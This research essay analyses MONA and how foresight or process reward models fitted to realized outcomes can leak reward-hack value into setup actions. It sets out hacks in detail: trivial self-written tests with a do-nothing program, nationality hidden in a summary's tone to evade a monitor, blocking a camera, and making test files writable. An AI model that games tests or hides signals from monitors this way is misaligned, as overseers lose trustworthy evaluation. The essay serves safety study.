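# Training foresight models on realized outcomes and the leakage of reward hacks

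## What a foresight model is and why its training labels matter

A foresight model is a learned model that scores an agent's action, or the state it leads to, by its predicted contribution to later success. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. On a long task, the reward for an early action usually comes late, so ordinary RL passes reward back from later steps to earlier ones. Developers can instead train each action on its immediate reward plus a foresight model's score for how promising the action looks. Some safety researchers favour this option because passing reward back also teaches agents to set up cheats several steps in advance. The foresight model's training labels can be people's predictions about whether an action will help, or realized outcomes, meaning the scores that whole episodes actually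 received. The choice matters because some of those scores may come from cheating, and the model can then learn that preparing to cheat is valuable.

A coding task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a simple example of the cheating. A language model was given a programming problem in plain English and asked for ten unit tests, small checks that pair an input with the right output. It then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. A separate language model graded the tests, with instructions to check whether each was valid and correct, but no instruction to check whether together they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary RL, the model being trained was exploiting that gap. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted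 list as the input, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Every test was correct and the program passed them all, but it could not sort.

In RL, a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; here an action is a whole text (the tests, then the program). An *episode* is one run from problem to graded program, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state onward under a given policy. The *observed reward* is the reward the training environment actually gives, including any earned through loopholes, and an *exploit* is behaviour that earns observed reward in a way the designers would reject. A state that contains ten copies of an easy test has a high value in this technical sense, even though it is not a good state for someone who wants a sorting program.

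Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacks. In a single-step hack, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself. In a multi-step hack, the policy follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed for the return and none is enough alone. The trivial tests are a *setup action*, because writing them brings no extra reward until a trivial program follows. The same task also allows a single-step hack, in which the agent writes decent tests and then a program with a special case for each test input that prints the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this hack with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code, which they could do because the trick is visible in a single answer. They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, since early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead into situations that no human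 has seen before. They call their argument for preferring single-step hacks pragmatic, and nothing guarantees that a single step is easy to judge.

### The ordinary objective and the MONA objective

Ordinary RL looks for the policy that maximizes the reward for the current action plus everything expected to follow:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \,\big]$$

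Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $\pi(s_i)$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ takes there, and $r_i$ is the reward for that action. $T$ is the last step of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the episode might unfold. The terms after $r_i$ make up the discounted value of the next state, which is how an easy pass at step two raises the value of the tests at step one.

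Some invented numbers illustrate this channel. In the coding task, the grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the grade for the program. Suppose that thorough tests lead to a program that passes seven out of ten, that trivial tests lead to one that passes all ten, and that the grader finds every test correct. Ignoring discounting and the length penalty, ordinary RL credits writing thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and writing trivial tests with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. The difference comes entirely from the program's grade, which arrives one step after the tests are written.

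*Myopic optimization* deletes those later terms and trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. The difference of 0.3 then never reaches the tests. Unfortunately neither does anything else from the future, so an agent trained this way has no reason to take a useful preparatory step either. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, puts foresight back in through the reward:

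$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left( r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the instantaneous reward, normally the one the environment already provides. The second, $r^A$, is *approval*, an estimate by an *overseer* (a person or a model) of how much the action improved the agent's future prospects. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans under this objective, as long as the overseer recognizes how each step helps. In this setting, a foresight model is a learned model that supplies $r^A$.

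Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest theorem about how MONA changes an agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable when a causal path runs from its action, through that variable, to the quantity that its training maximizes. In ordinary RL these paths run through every later state and reward, while in MONA they run only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore keeps an incentive to make an action look good to the overseer, but loses the incentive to arrange a payoff for a later step. The theorem covers only incentives under a given approval signal, and it assumes that the approval does not itself carry the later payoff. It does not rule out that a policy might stumble on a setup action that earns high approval.

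### Three environments

In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary RL and MONA the same supervision and changed only whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards. Two of the three environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model by 2025 standards, in two-step episodes. The third was a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square.

**Test-driven Development** is the coding task above. It uses the grade for the tests in place of a separate approval signal. Over ten random seeds, ordinary RL reached the higher observed return, but MONA did better on held-out tests that neither agent had written. The two agents began to differ before the cheating became obvious. Partway through training, on a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the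 MONA agent also tested whole sentences, one-letter strings and a lone space. The prompt told the model to be a "bad programmer" because Gemini had already trained so heavily on such problems that RL would otherwise have had little to improve.

It is less clear why MONA avoided the trivial tests. In the invented numbers, trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.1 once the 0.3 is gone, so the reward doesn't favor the thorough ones. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, about this in an interview. Lindner answered that the grader's instructions mentioned only correctness, but that it probably also slightly preferred more comprehensive tests, as a human would who found ten identical tests strange. He added that the team never ran the version with a pure correctness reward. If he is right, a slight preference in the approval decided the result. That is encouraging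 for MONA with a sensible overseer, but it should worry anyone planning to replace the overseer with a foresight model, since a slight preference the other way should be enough to bring the trivial tests back.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method paper on training one model to write both programs and tests, warns of the same failure, which suggests the case is realistic. It notes that naive rewards for tests, such as whether correct programs pass them, favour trivial or overly permissive tests. That paper has ground-truth tests to correct the problem, while the DeepMind task represents work where nobody has them.

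In **Loan Application**, the model summarizes a synthetic loan application and then, seeing only that summary, accepts or rejects the application. A second model reads the summary and penalizes any hint of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged roughly 0.4. Ordinary RL averaged well above that, which is impossible without using nationality, yet both agents' penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1.

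The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When two applications differed only in the word "Welsh" or "English", its summaries gave the same facts but used more doubtful language for the English applicant. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the nationality in the application while keeping the original correct answer. The ordinary agent's score collapsed, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. To check that the trick took two steps, they also gave the summaries to a copy of the model without this training. Early in ordinary RL, the copy could exploit the slanted summaries without much help. Later, the agent's own decisions did better than the copy's, a sign that training had produced a code shared by the summary and decision steps. The penalty for mentioning nationality seems to have had little to do with this. In one run the team accidentally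 flipped its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the agent still hid it in the tone.

**Camera Dropbox** has longer episodes and a cleaner approval signal. The agent should push one box into a hole on a 4×4 board. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect a reward of 1 for each. Every move carries a penalty of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval signal on an ideal reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. They worked out the best policy for that reward and used that policy's value function as the approval. With this approval, the fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, but an agent that optimized over a long enough stretch of the episode did.

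The team repeated the comparison with a neural network and PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the team's released data without rerunning the training. Ordinary PPO ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Another PPO experiment started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. Without this experiment, MONA's success could have been explained by the agent never trying the exploit. Here the agent began with the exploit and gave it up once it was no longer rewarded.

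The results all point the same way, but they come from small systems. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but had not managed to, partly because multi-turn RL on language models was harder when they began. They also tried a multi-agent auction, expecting ordinary RL to teach the bidders to collude. It did not, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems at the time probably did not need MONA. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, describes multi-step gaming of evaluators as a feature of agents built on language models and lists MONA among the responses.

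### The case for fitting foresight to what happened

Someone has to supply the approval, and its quality matters. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the myopic agent behaved as intended less consistently. When they removed the approval, the agent could solve the task only by optimizing further ahead, which MONA is designed to avoid. Good foresight from people is slow to collect, though, and Lindner told Filan that producing it probably takes more resources than MONA saves elsewhere in training.

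Realized outcomes, by comparison, take almost no extra work to collect. Once an episode has run, its score can label every action in it. Coding already has the tools for this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes automated pipelines that build executable tests at scale, and says that passing or failing such tests is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for coding tasks of this kind. *Code-A1* (2026) reports that language models increasingly write the tests themselves, and that researchers use pass rates on them directly as a reward. A common way to score an intermediate step of a solution is to sample several continuations from it and count how many succeed. Anyone who wanted to train a foresight model for a coding agent would find millions of labels already available.

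Human forecasts can also be wrong, and the standard example comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing against the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is slightly unfair, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. As a better example, he points to several accepted openings that Go programs overturned. The programs' moves looked bad to human players until someone played the position forward ten moves or so. A model trained on the results of finished games would not have this bias against them.

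One theorem supports using outcome labels. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy for the environment's reward, then MONA recovers an optimal policy for that reward, even though it optimizes one step at a time. But in an environment with a loophole, the optimal policy for the observed reward may well be one that exploits the loophole. An approval signal that perfectly predicted observed reward would then teach a myopic agent to block the camera.

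### The rule against outcome-dependent approval

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action". The overseer can still write a scoring rule by hand, train a model on human preferences, have another AI judge the action by stated principles, or spend weeks researching a single decision. The rule excludes step rewards derived from outcomes, including, as they point out, several popular kinds of automatically generated step-level feedback. In the extreme case, an overseer who runs the real episode and uses its return as approval is doing ordinary RL. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke the rule by basing approval on simulated completions of the loan task, and the hidden nationality signal returned.

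Prediction markets show that the boundary is less clear than the wording suggests. Traders who bet on an action's eventual reward set the price before seeing any consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues list such a market among the permitted sources of approval. But they also warn that traders in the loan task might notice the slanted summary, predict a high reward and push up the approval without anyone objecting. In the interview, Lindner called this outcome reward "leaking" into the approval. Filan said in passing that the problem arises when an overseer foresees that an action will lead to high reward but misses what is wrong with how it gets there. An overseer who cannot foresee the reward is harmless, and so is one who foresees it and also sees that the route is bad.

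A foresight model fitted to observed reward is that overseer almost by construction. Its labels record only how much each episode scored, so they don't distinguish a program that sorts from one that passed ten copies of one easy test. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests, and false positives get the same training labels as real successes. The better such a model predicts reward, the more reliably it can credit a setup action for the exploit that follows. From here on, *leakage* means the passage of an exploit's reward from realized outcomes into the scores of setup actions.

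Still, the approval in Camera Dropbox was also a value function, computed from how episodes would turn out. It produced no hacking because the policy used to compute it never blocked the camera and the reward counted a second box as a loss. Designers rarely have such a policy or reward, and if they had a perfect reward, they could train on it directly. But the example suggests that outcome labels cause hacking through the exploits recorded in them, so a designer might be able to remove the exploits and keep the outcomes. In March 2026, Heath still considered the effect of outcome dependence an open problem. His small pilot with a learned approval model produced no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, which was too weak a result to settle the question. It is still unclear under what conditions a foresight model trained on realized outcomes brings back multi-step hacks, and whether some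 choice of labels, data and training regime lets designers break the rule safely.

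## When an exploit's payoff raises the value of the action that sets it up

The simplest case has one setup action, one exploit, and a foresight model that is fitted once and not updated. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and the episode scores 1 if the test suite passes at the end and 0 otherwise. Early on, the agent can make the file of expected test results writable. This earns nothing by itself, but it lets the agent later overwrite the expected results with whatever its own program prints, so that every test passes. The agent could instead spend the same effort reading the code that contains the bug.

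Three probabilities determine how these two early actions score. The *continuation policy* is whatever policy finishes the episode from that point. Let $h$ be the chance that it uses the exploit once the file is writable. If it doesn't, it fixes the bug honestly with probability $p_0$. If the agent skipped the setup and read the code instead, the exploit is out of reach and the continuation policy fixes the bug with probability $p_1$. The exploit always pays 1, so the average realized outcomes are:

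$$V(\text{setup}) = h + (1-h)\,p_0 \qquad\qquad V(\text{no setup}) = p_1$$

A model fitted to realized outcomes learns these two averages. It scores the setup higher when $h + (1-h)p_0 > p_1$, which rearranges to $h(1-p_0) > p_1 - p_0$. The left side is what the exploit adds to the setup's average, and the right side is what the setup costs in honest success. Dividing by $1-p_0$ gives a threshold for $h$:

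$$h > \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

With hypothetical values of $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

| Chance of exploiting after the setup, $h$ | Score of the setup | Score of reading the code | Rate of real fixes after the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

At $h = 0.1$, exploits raise the setup's score from 0.50 to 0.55, but an agent trained on the scores still learns to read the code, so there is effectively no leak. At $h = 0.6$, the setup scores 0.10 higher than reading the code, even though the continuation policy then fixes the bug only a fifth of the time.

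The threshold can be much lower than 0.4. If the setup doesn't reduce the chance of honest success, $p_0$ equals $p_1$ and any exploit rate above zero makes the setup score higher. Hard tasks also have low thresholds, because honest work rarely succeeds on them. With $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_0 = 0.05$, the setup halves the chance of a real fix, yet it scores higher once the continuation policy exploits a little more than 5% of the time. A bigger payoff also lowers the threshold. An exploit worth 2, like scoring with both boxes in Camera Dropbox, would lower it in the running example from 0.4 to about 0.13.

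The DeepMind coding task may be even worse. Honest programs also pass trivial tests more easily, so $p_0$ is probably higher than $p_1$ here, which would make the threshold negative. A model fitted to the observed reward would then favour trivial tests even if the continuation policy always wrote honest programs.

### A perfectly accurate model still leaks

The foresight model is predicting correctly in this calculation. Suppose the agent made the file writable in 1,000 episodes, with $h = 0.6$. About 600 end with the exploit, 200 with an honest fix and 200 in failure, so the labels are 800 ones and 200 zeros. Training typically penalizes the squared difference between score and label, and the mean label, 0.80, minimizes this penalty. (Log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, has the same minimum.) More data or a larger model only brings the score closer to 0.80. A designer who checked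 the model on held-out episodes would find it well calibrated, since 80% of the episodes with this score end with a passing test suite.

A second theorem in the MONA paper supports the same point from the agent's side. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value function of some expert policy, which need not be optimal, then the MONA agent earns at least as much expected return as that expert from every state. This holds because picking the best action according to a policy's value function is one round of policy improvement, a standard procedure that never lowers expected return. The paper offers the result as a reason to prefer MONA to plain imitation, which can only match the expert. But the return in the theorem is the observed return, which includes reward from exploits.

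In the running example, suppose the policy behind the training data makes the file writable in one episode in ten and uses the exploit in 60% of those episodes. Its tests pass in 71% of all episodes, but it fixes the bug in 65%. An agent trained on the model's scores learns to make the file writable every time. Myopic optimization doesn't prevent the exploit that follows. Once the file is writable, the exploit is a single action with an immediate reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, so the agent also learns to exploit every time. (Refitting the model on these new episodes would raise $h$ further.) The tests now pass in every episode, and the agent fixes no bugs. The theorem's guarantee still holds, because the observed return has risen from 0.71 to 1.

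This differs from an older worry about approval, which Filan raised with Lindner and traced to a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book, and an overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the rest will go. The overseer foresees pro-AI propaganda but approves anyway, perhaps because it is persuasive or because the book would sell. A myopic agent would then learn to write the opening of a propaganda book. This requires the overseer to foresee the book and misjudge it. A foresight model fitted to sales figures would reward the same opening if such books had sold well, even if no one misjudged them.

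### Five conditions for a leak

The calculation relies on five conditions, and in this simple setting the leak stops if any one of them fails.

The leak occurs only if the labels count the exploit as a success. If an audit scores every exploited episode 0, the setup's average falls to $(1-h)p_0$, which is at most 0.50 in the running example and 0.20 at $h = 0.6$. The setup then never scores higher than reading the code, and more frequent exploitation lowers its score. An audit that misses some exploits leaves a smaller version of the original problem. For the same reason, Heath's pilot with no hacking and very little intended behaviour is not evidence about the leak. He trained two classifiers to predict the probabilities of intended and hacked behaviour, and used the first minus the second as approval, so an exploit lowers the score. At $h = 0.6$ the setup would score 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40,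 against 0.70 for reading the code. Heath fairly calls this a learned outcome classifier, but its training labels already identified which outcomes were hacks.

The continuation policy also has to complete the exploit at a rate above the threshold. One way to keep $h$ low is to choose who finishes the episode. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of constructing approval by how safe they expect them to be, and the ranking depends partly on this choice. If the AI finishes the episode in a perfect simulator, they expect roughly the incentives of ordinary RL. If the overseer finishes it, the approval can't reward a hack that the overseer would almost never carry out.

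It can still reward hacks that the overseer carries out unknowingly. An agent that can influence the overseer has an incentive to take the first step of a hack and steer the overseer into taking the second. For example, a loan officer who knows nothing about the code may still turn down an applicant because a slanted summary makes the applicant's finances sound doubtful. So $h$ measures what the continuation policy does, whatever its intentions. A designer who estimates $h$ by asking how often a well-meaning policy would *choose* to cheat will underestimate it.

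In the comments on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a contributor to the MONA project made a similar point about another scheme, in which a stronger model writes one step of reasoning, a weaker model finishes the problem, and the stronger model receives a reward based on the final result. The contributor liked that the scheme was grounded in real outcomes but thought the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack. Another commenter replied that the weaker model would need to reject bad subgoals very reliably, or the stronger one would use part of its reasoning to steer it towards them.

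The third condition is that the foresight model's inputs let it distinguish states with the setup from states without it. If it can't tell writable files from read-only ones, it gives both the same average value. With setups in a tenth of the episodes and $h = 0.6$, that average is 0.71, and the agent gains nothing by making the file writable. The model can distinguish the states without any concept of cheating, by using any feature that correlates with the setup, such as a file permission or a doubtful tone. A model too crude to pick up such features would probably also miss the differences between good and bad honest steps, which would make it a poor source of foresight. Heath says the absence of hacking in his own pilot may only mean that his classifiers, which were simple logistic models, were too weak to train a coherent policy of any sort.

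Setups must also occur in the training data, or the model must reach them by generalizing from something similar. (Exploits missing from the data are a separate problem.) Rarity slows the model's learning of a setup's score but doesn't change the score. If 1% of 10,000 episodes contain a setup, the model trains on 100 setups, of which about 80 have a label of 1. The standard error of that average is about 0.04, so even this small sample is enough to place the setup's score above 0.70 with fair confidence. A designer who looked at the whole dataset would see an exploit in only 0.6% of episodes and could easily conclude that the data were clean.

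Finally, training has to use the score to reward the setup action. If the scores only appear on a dashboard for engineers, they can be badly inflated without changing the agent. The agent also has to try the setup occasionally, since RL can't reinforce an action that never occurs. Inflated scores can still cause harm when they aren't used in training. If a developer samples several candidate actions from a finished agent and runs the one with the highest score, that selection will favor setups.

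A second source of reward can cancel the leak, but only if it penalizes the setup by more than the leaked gain. In the DeepMind coding task, a slight preference in the grader was probably enough to keep trivial tests out. Filan drew the general conclusion that training will discourage preparing a hack if doing so lowers the current reward even slightly. That is right when no future gain offsets the penalty, but a leaking foresight model adds such a gain. At $h = 0.6$, an overseer would have to mark the setup down by more than 0.10, and at $h = 1$ by more than 0.30. An overseer who only has a vague sense that something is odd might not mark it down that much.

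### Why MONA's theorem does not exclude the leak

It would be natural to expect MONA's theorem about incentives to rule this out, since it concerns exactly the incentive to arrange later payoffs. To see why it doesn't, it helps to have the formal version. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply the framework. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for the agent's decision $D$, nodes for the features of the world, and nodes for the utility $U$ that the agent maximizes. Arrows show which nodes directly affect which. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

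$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under the decision $d$, with the agent's actual decision otherwise unchanged. If the two sides differ, the agent could use control of $X$ to change its utility.

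Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Without a path from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision doesn't change $X$, and without a path from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ doesn't change the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal. Conversely, for any graph with the full path, they construct a case in which the two sides differ.

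MONA's theorem, which Farquhar and colleagues number 3.1, applies this criterion to an action $a_i$ and finds no control incentive on any state or reward after step $i$. The proof consists of reading paths off two diagrams. In ordinary RL, every later reward $r_j$ belongs to the utility, and this path leads to it:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

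In the MONA diagram, the only utility nodes for action $a_i$ are the immediate reward and the approval. Later rewards have no arrows leading to them, so no path through a later state reaches a utility node.

The proof requires that no arrow run from later states into the approval. An overseer who plays out the real episode and approves of its result adds such an arrow, but a frozen foresight model doesn't, even if it was trained entirely on realized outcomes. Its score depends only on the current state, the action and its weights, which the agent can't change because the developers fixed them before the episode began. The diagram is therefore the same as for a careful human overseer, and the theorem holds. The exploit's value still reaches the agent through the score, because training on earlier episodes stored it in the weights.

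Suppose the developers freeze the model at $h = 0.6$, then discover the exploit and change the environment so that overwriting the expected results scores 0. Under ordinary RL, the value of making the file writable soon drops below 0.70. It falls to 0.20 if the continuation policy keeps trying the exploit, and to 0.50 if it stops cheating. Under MONA with the frozen model, making the file writable still earns 0.80. The theorem is correct that this agent gains nothing from the later reward and has no incentive to bring it about, but the agent still makes the file writable. In this one respect, a stored leak is more persistent than the ordinary incentive, because fixing the environment doesn't remove it.

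Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of instrumental control incentives leaves out side effects, so every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way without having any incentive to control it. Under a leaking foresight model, every optimal policy might block the camera or prepare the test file, and the later states would count as side effects. The absence of an incentive depends only on the structure of the diagram, but the problem is in the numbers inside the approval node.

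Farquhar and colleagues accept that a myopic agent may still stumble on a multi-step hack, but they regard finding one "by accident" as much less dangerous than searching for one. That seems reasonable when approval comes from people who don't know about the hack, since its first step would look attractive to them only by luck. The agent is more likely to find the hack when approval comes from an outcome-trained model, because the policy that produced the training data has already found the exploit and the model has learned to score its first step highly.

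In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say they trust foresight that comes through the reward because a person designs the reward, which guarantees that the agent learns actions a person predicted would be valuable. A foresight model fitted to outcomes removes that guarantee because no person needs to have predicted an action's value.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a close precedent for this problem in the 2021 paper behind the theorem. A system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks has an incentive to influence the user's opinions, because a more emotional user may click more predictably. They propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. In the new diagram, no path runs from the user's opinions to the reward, so the control incentive disappears. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design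 as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed.

The new diagram is not enough, so Everitt and colleagues add a condition on the training data. The click model has to predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the changes of opinion that earlier posts caused. Otherwise the recommender can earn reward for posts that appeal only to a user whose opinions other posts have already changed. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The model can then learn from real clicks by users whom earlier posts had no chance to manipulate.

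## Monte Carlo step labels in process reward models

Developers already train foresight models on realized outcomes at large scale, mostly for mathematics. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Experts can label the steps by hand, but this is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore estimate the labels from outcomes by repeated random sampling, which is called Monte Carlo estimation.

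*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) describes the procedure that much later work follows. It starts with a maths problem with a known answer and splits a written solution into steps. For each step, a language model called the continuation policy receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then finishes the solution $K$ times. A program compares the $K$ final answers with the known answer.

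Let $a_j$ be the final answer of the $j$-th continuation from step $i$, and let $a^*$ be the known answer. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard label records whether any of them did:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*) \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\ \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The PRM learns to output a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of the solution's $M$ steps by minimizing the cross-entropy, or log loss:

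$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step for about 440,000 solutions. They trained the PRM on hard labels, mainly because these fit standard language-model software. When they trained the language model Mistral-7B with a PRM score as the reward after every step, its accuracy on the school problems in the GSM8K dataset rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when it received a single reward at the end of each solution.

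### Cheaper ways to get the labels

Sampling from every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations at $K = 8$. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this sampling by searching only for the first error in a wrong solution. Its algorithm, OmegaPRM, samples eight continuations from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. For 16 steps this takes about four rounds, or 32 continuations. OmegaPRM also stores old continuations in a tree and reuses them. Overall, it produced 75 times as many labels as the step-by-step method for the same computation.

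The search assumes that continuations never succeed from a wrong step or fail from a right one by bad luck. An exploit breaks that assumption. If even one continuation from the midpoint succeeds through an exploit, the search labels every step before it as correct, including the setup for the exploit and any honest mistakes.

The method that takes the least compute is to copy a solution's final outcome to each of its steps, with no extra sampling. This amounts to $K = 1$, with the original solution as the only continuation. Each label is very noisy, but its average is still the success rate of the policy that wrote the solutions. Given enough data, a PRM trained on copied labels should therefore learn the same scores as one trained on soft labels from that policy, so the leak does not require extra sampling.

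Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, uses something between the two for agents that act in an external environment. The method, AgentPRM, runs the agent several times on each task and groups the episodes by the states and actions they share. If $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at some time $t$, the label is their average discounted return from that point:

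$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\mathcal{G}(s,a)}\ \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Choudhury then rescales the labels to lie between 0 and 1. An action that occurs in only one episode simply gets that episode's return.

AgentPRM then trains the agent to prefer high-scoring actions at each turn, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. It passes no reward back from later turns, because the scores already account for them. This objective is very close to MONA's with a foresight model as the overseer, except that the scores come from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this combination of per-turn training and outcome-based scores. Choudhury chose the design because it was convenient to implement with existing training software, and safety played no part in the choice.

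### Value under a policy, or correctness of a step

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the label depends on which policy finishes the solution, though a step's correctness should not. A weak policy can fail after a correct step, and a strong one can repair a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

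This criticism applies only partly to a foresight model. Approval is supposed to reflect how much an action helps later, so value is roughly the right target, and a correct step that doesn't help should score low. But the label also depends on which policy finishes the episode and what the final check accepts. A developer who treats the label as a judgment of the step alone will miss both of these influences.

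Hard labels also distort the value they estimate. Suppose that after a setup the continuation policy passes the tests 10% of the time, always by the exploit, and that after an honest step it passes 5% of the time. The soft labels average 0.10 and 0.05. A hard label is positive unless all $K$ continuations fail, so a step with success rate $s$ gets a positive label with probability $1-(1-s)^K$. For $K = 8$:

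$$1 - 0.90^8 \approx 0.57 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.23. The order of the two steps is the same, so the threshold for a leak doesn't change. But the size of the gap matters when another part of the reward counts against the setup. If an overseer marked the setup down by 0.10, that penalty would outweigh the soft gap of 0.05 but not the hard gap of 0.23.

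At higher success rates, hard labels understate the setup's advantage. In the running example at $h = 0.6$, the setup succeeds 80% of the time and reading the code 70% of the time, but both get a positive hard label in more than 99.9% of cases. The switch from overstating to understating happens at a success rate of about 26%. Hard labels therefore exaggerate the value of exploits on difficult tasks, where the threshold for a leak is already low.

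A stricter rule would reduce this. If a positive label required three successes out of eight, the setup would get one only 4% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on three million samples and found that results got worse as the cut-off rose. They recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. That may well be right for maths, but it is also the rule most likely to give rare exploits a positive label.

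The evidence on whether to use hard or soft labels is mixed. Luo and colleagues measured 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues found hard labels clearly better, but only after filtering the data. None of the three groups considered exploits, which give a separate reason to prefer soft labels on difficult tasks.

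### Wrong steps that end in right answers

In mathematics, the closest thing to an exploit is a correct answer reached through wrong reasoning. The answer check gives such a solution full credit, though a teacher would mark it down for the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and compared them with the automatic labels. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attribute to false positives. This fits the formula above, since each extra continuation is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

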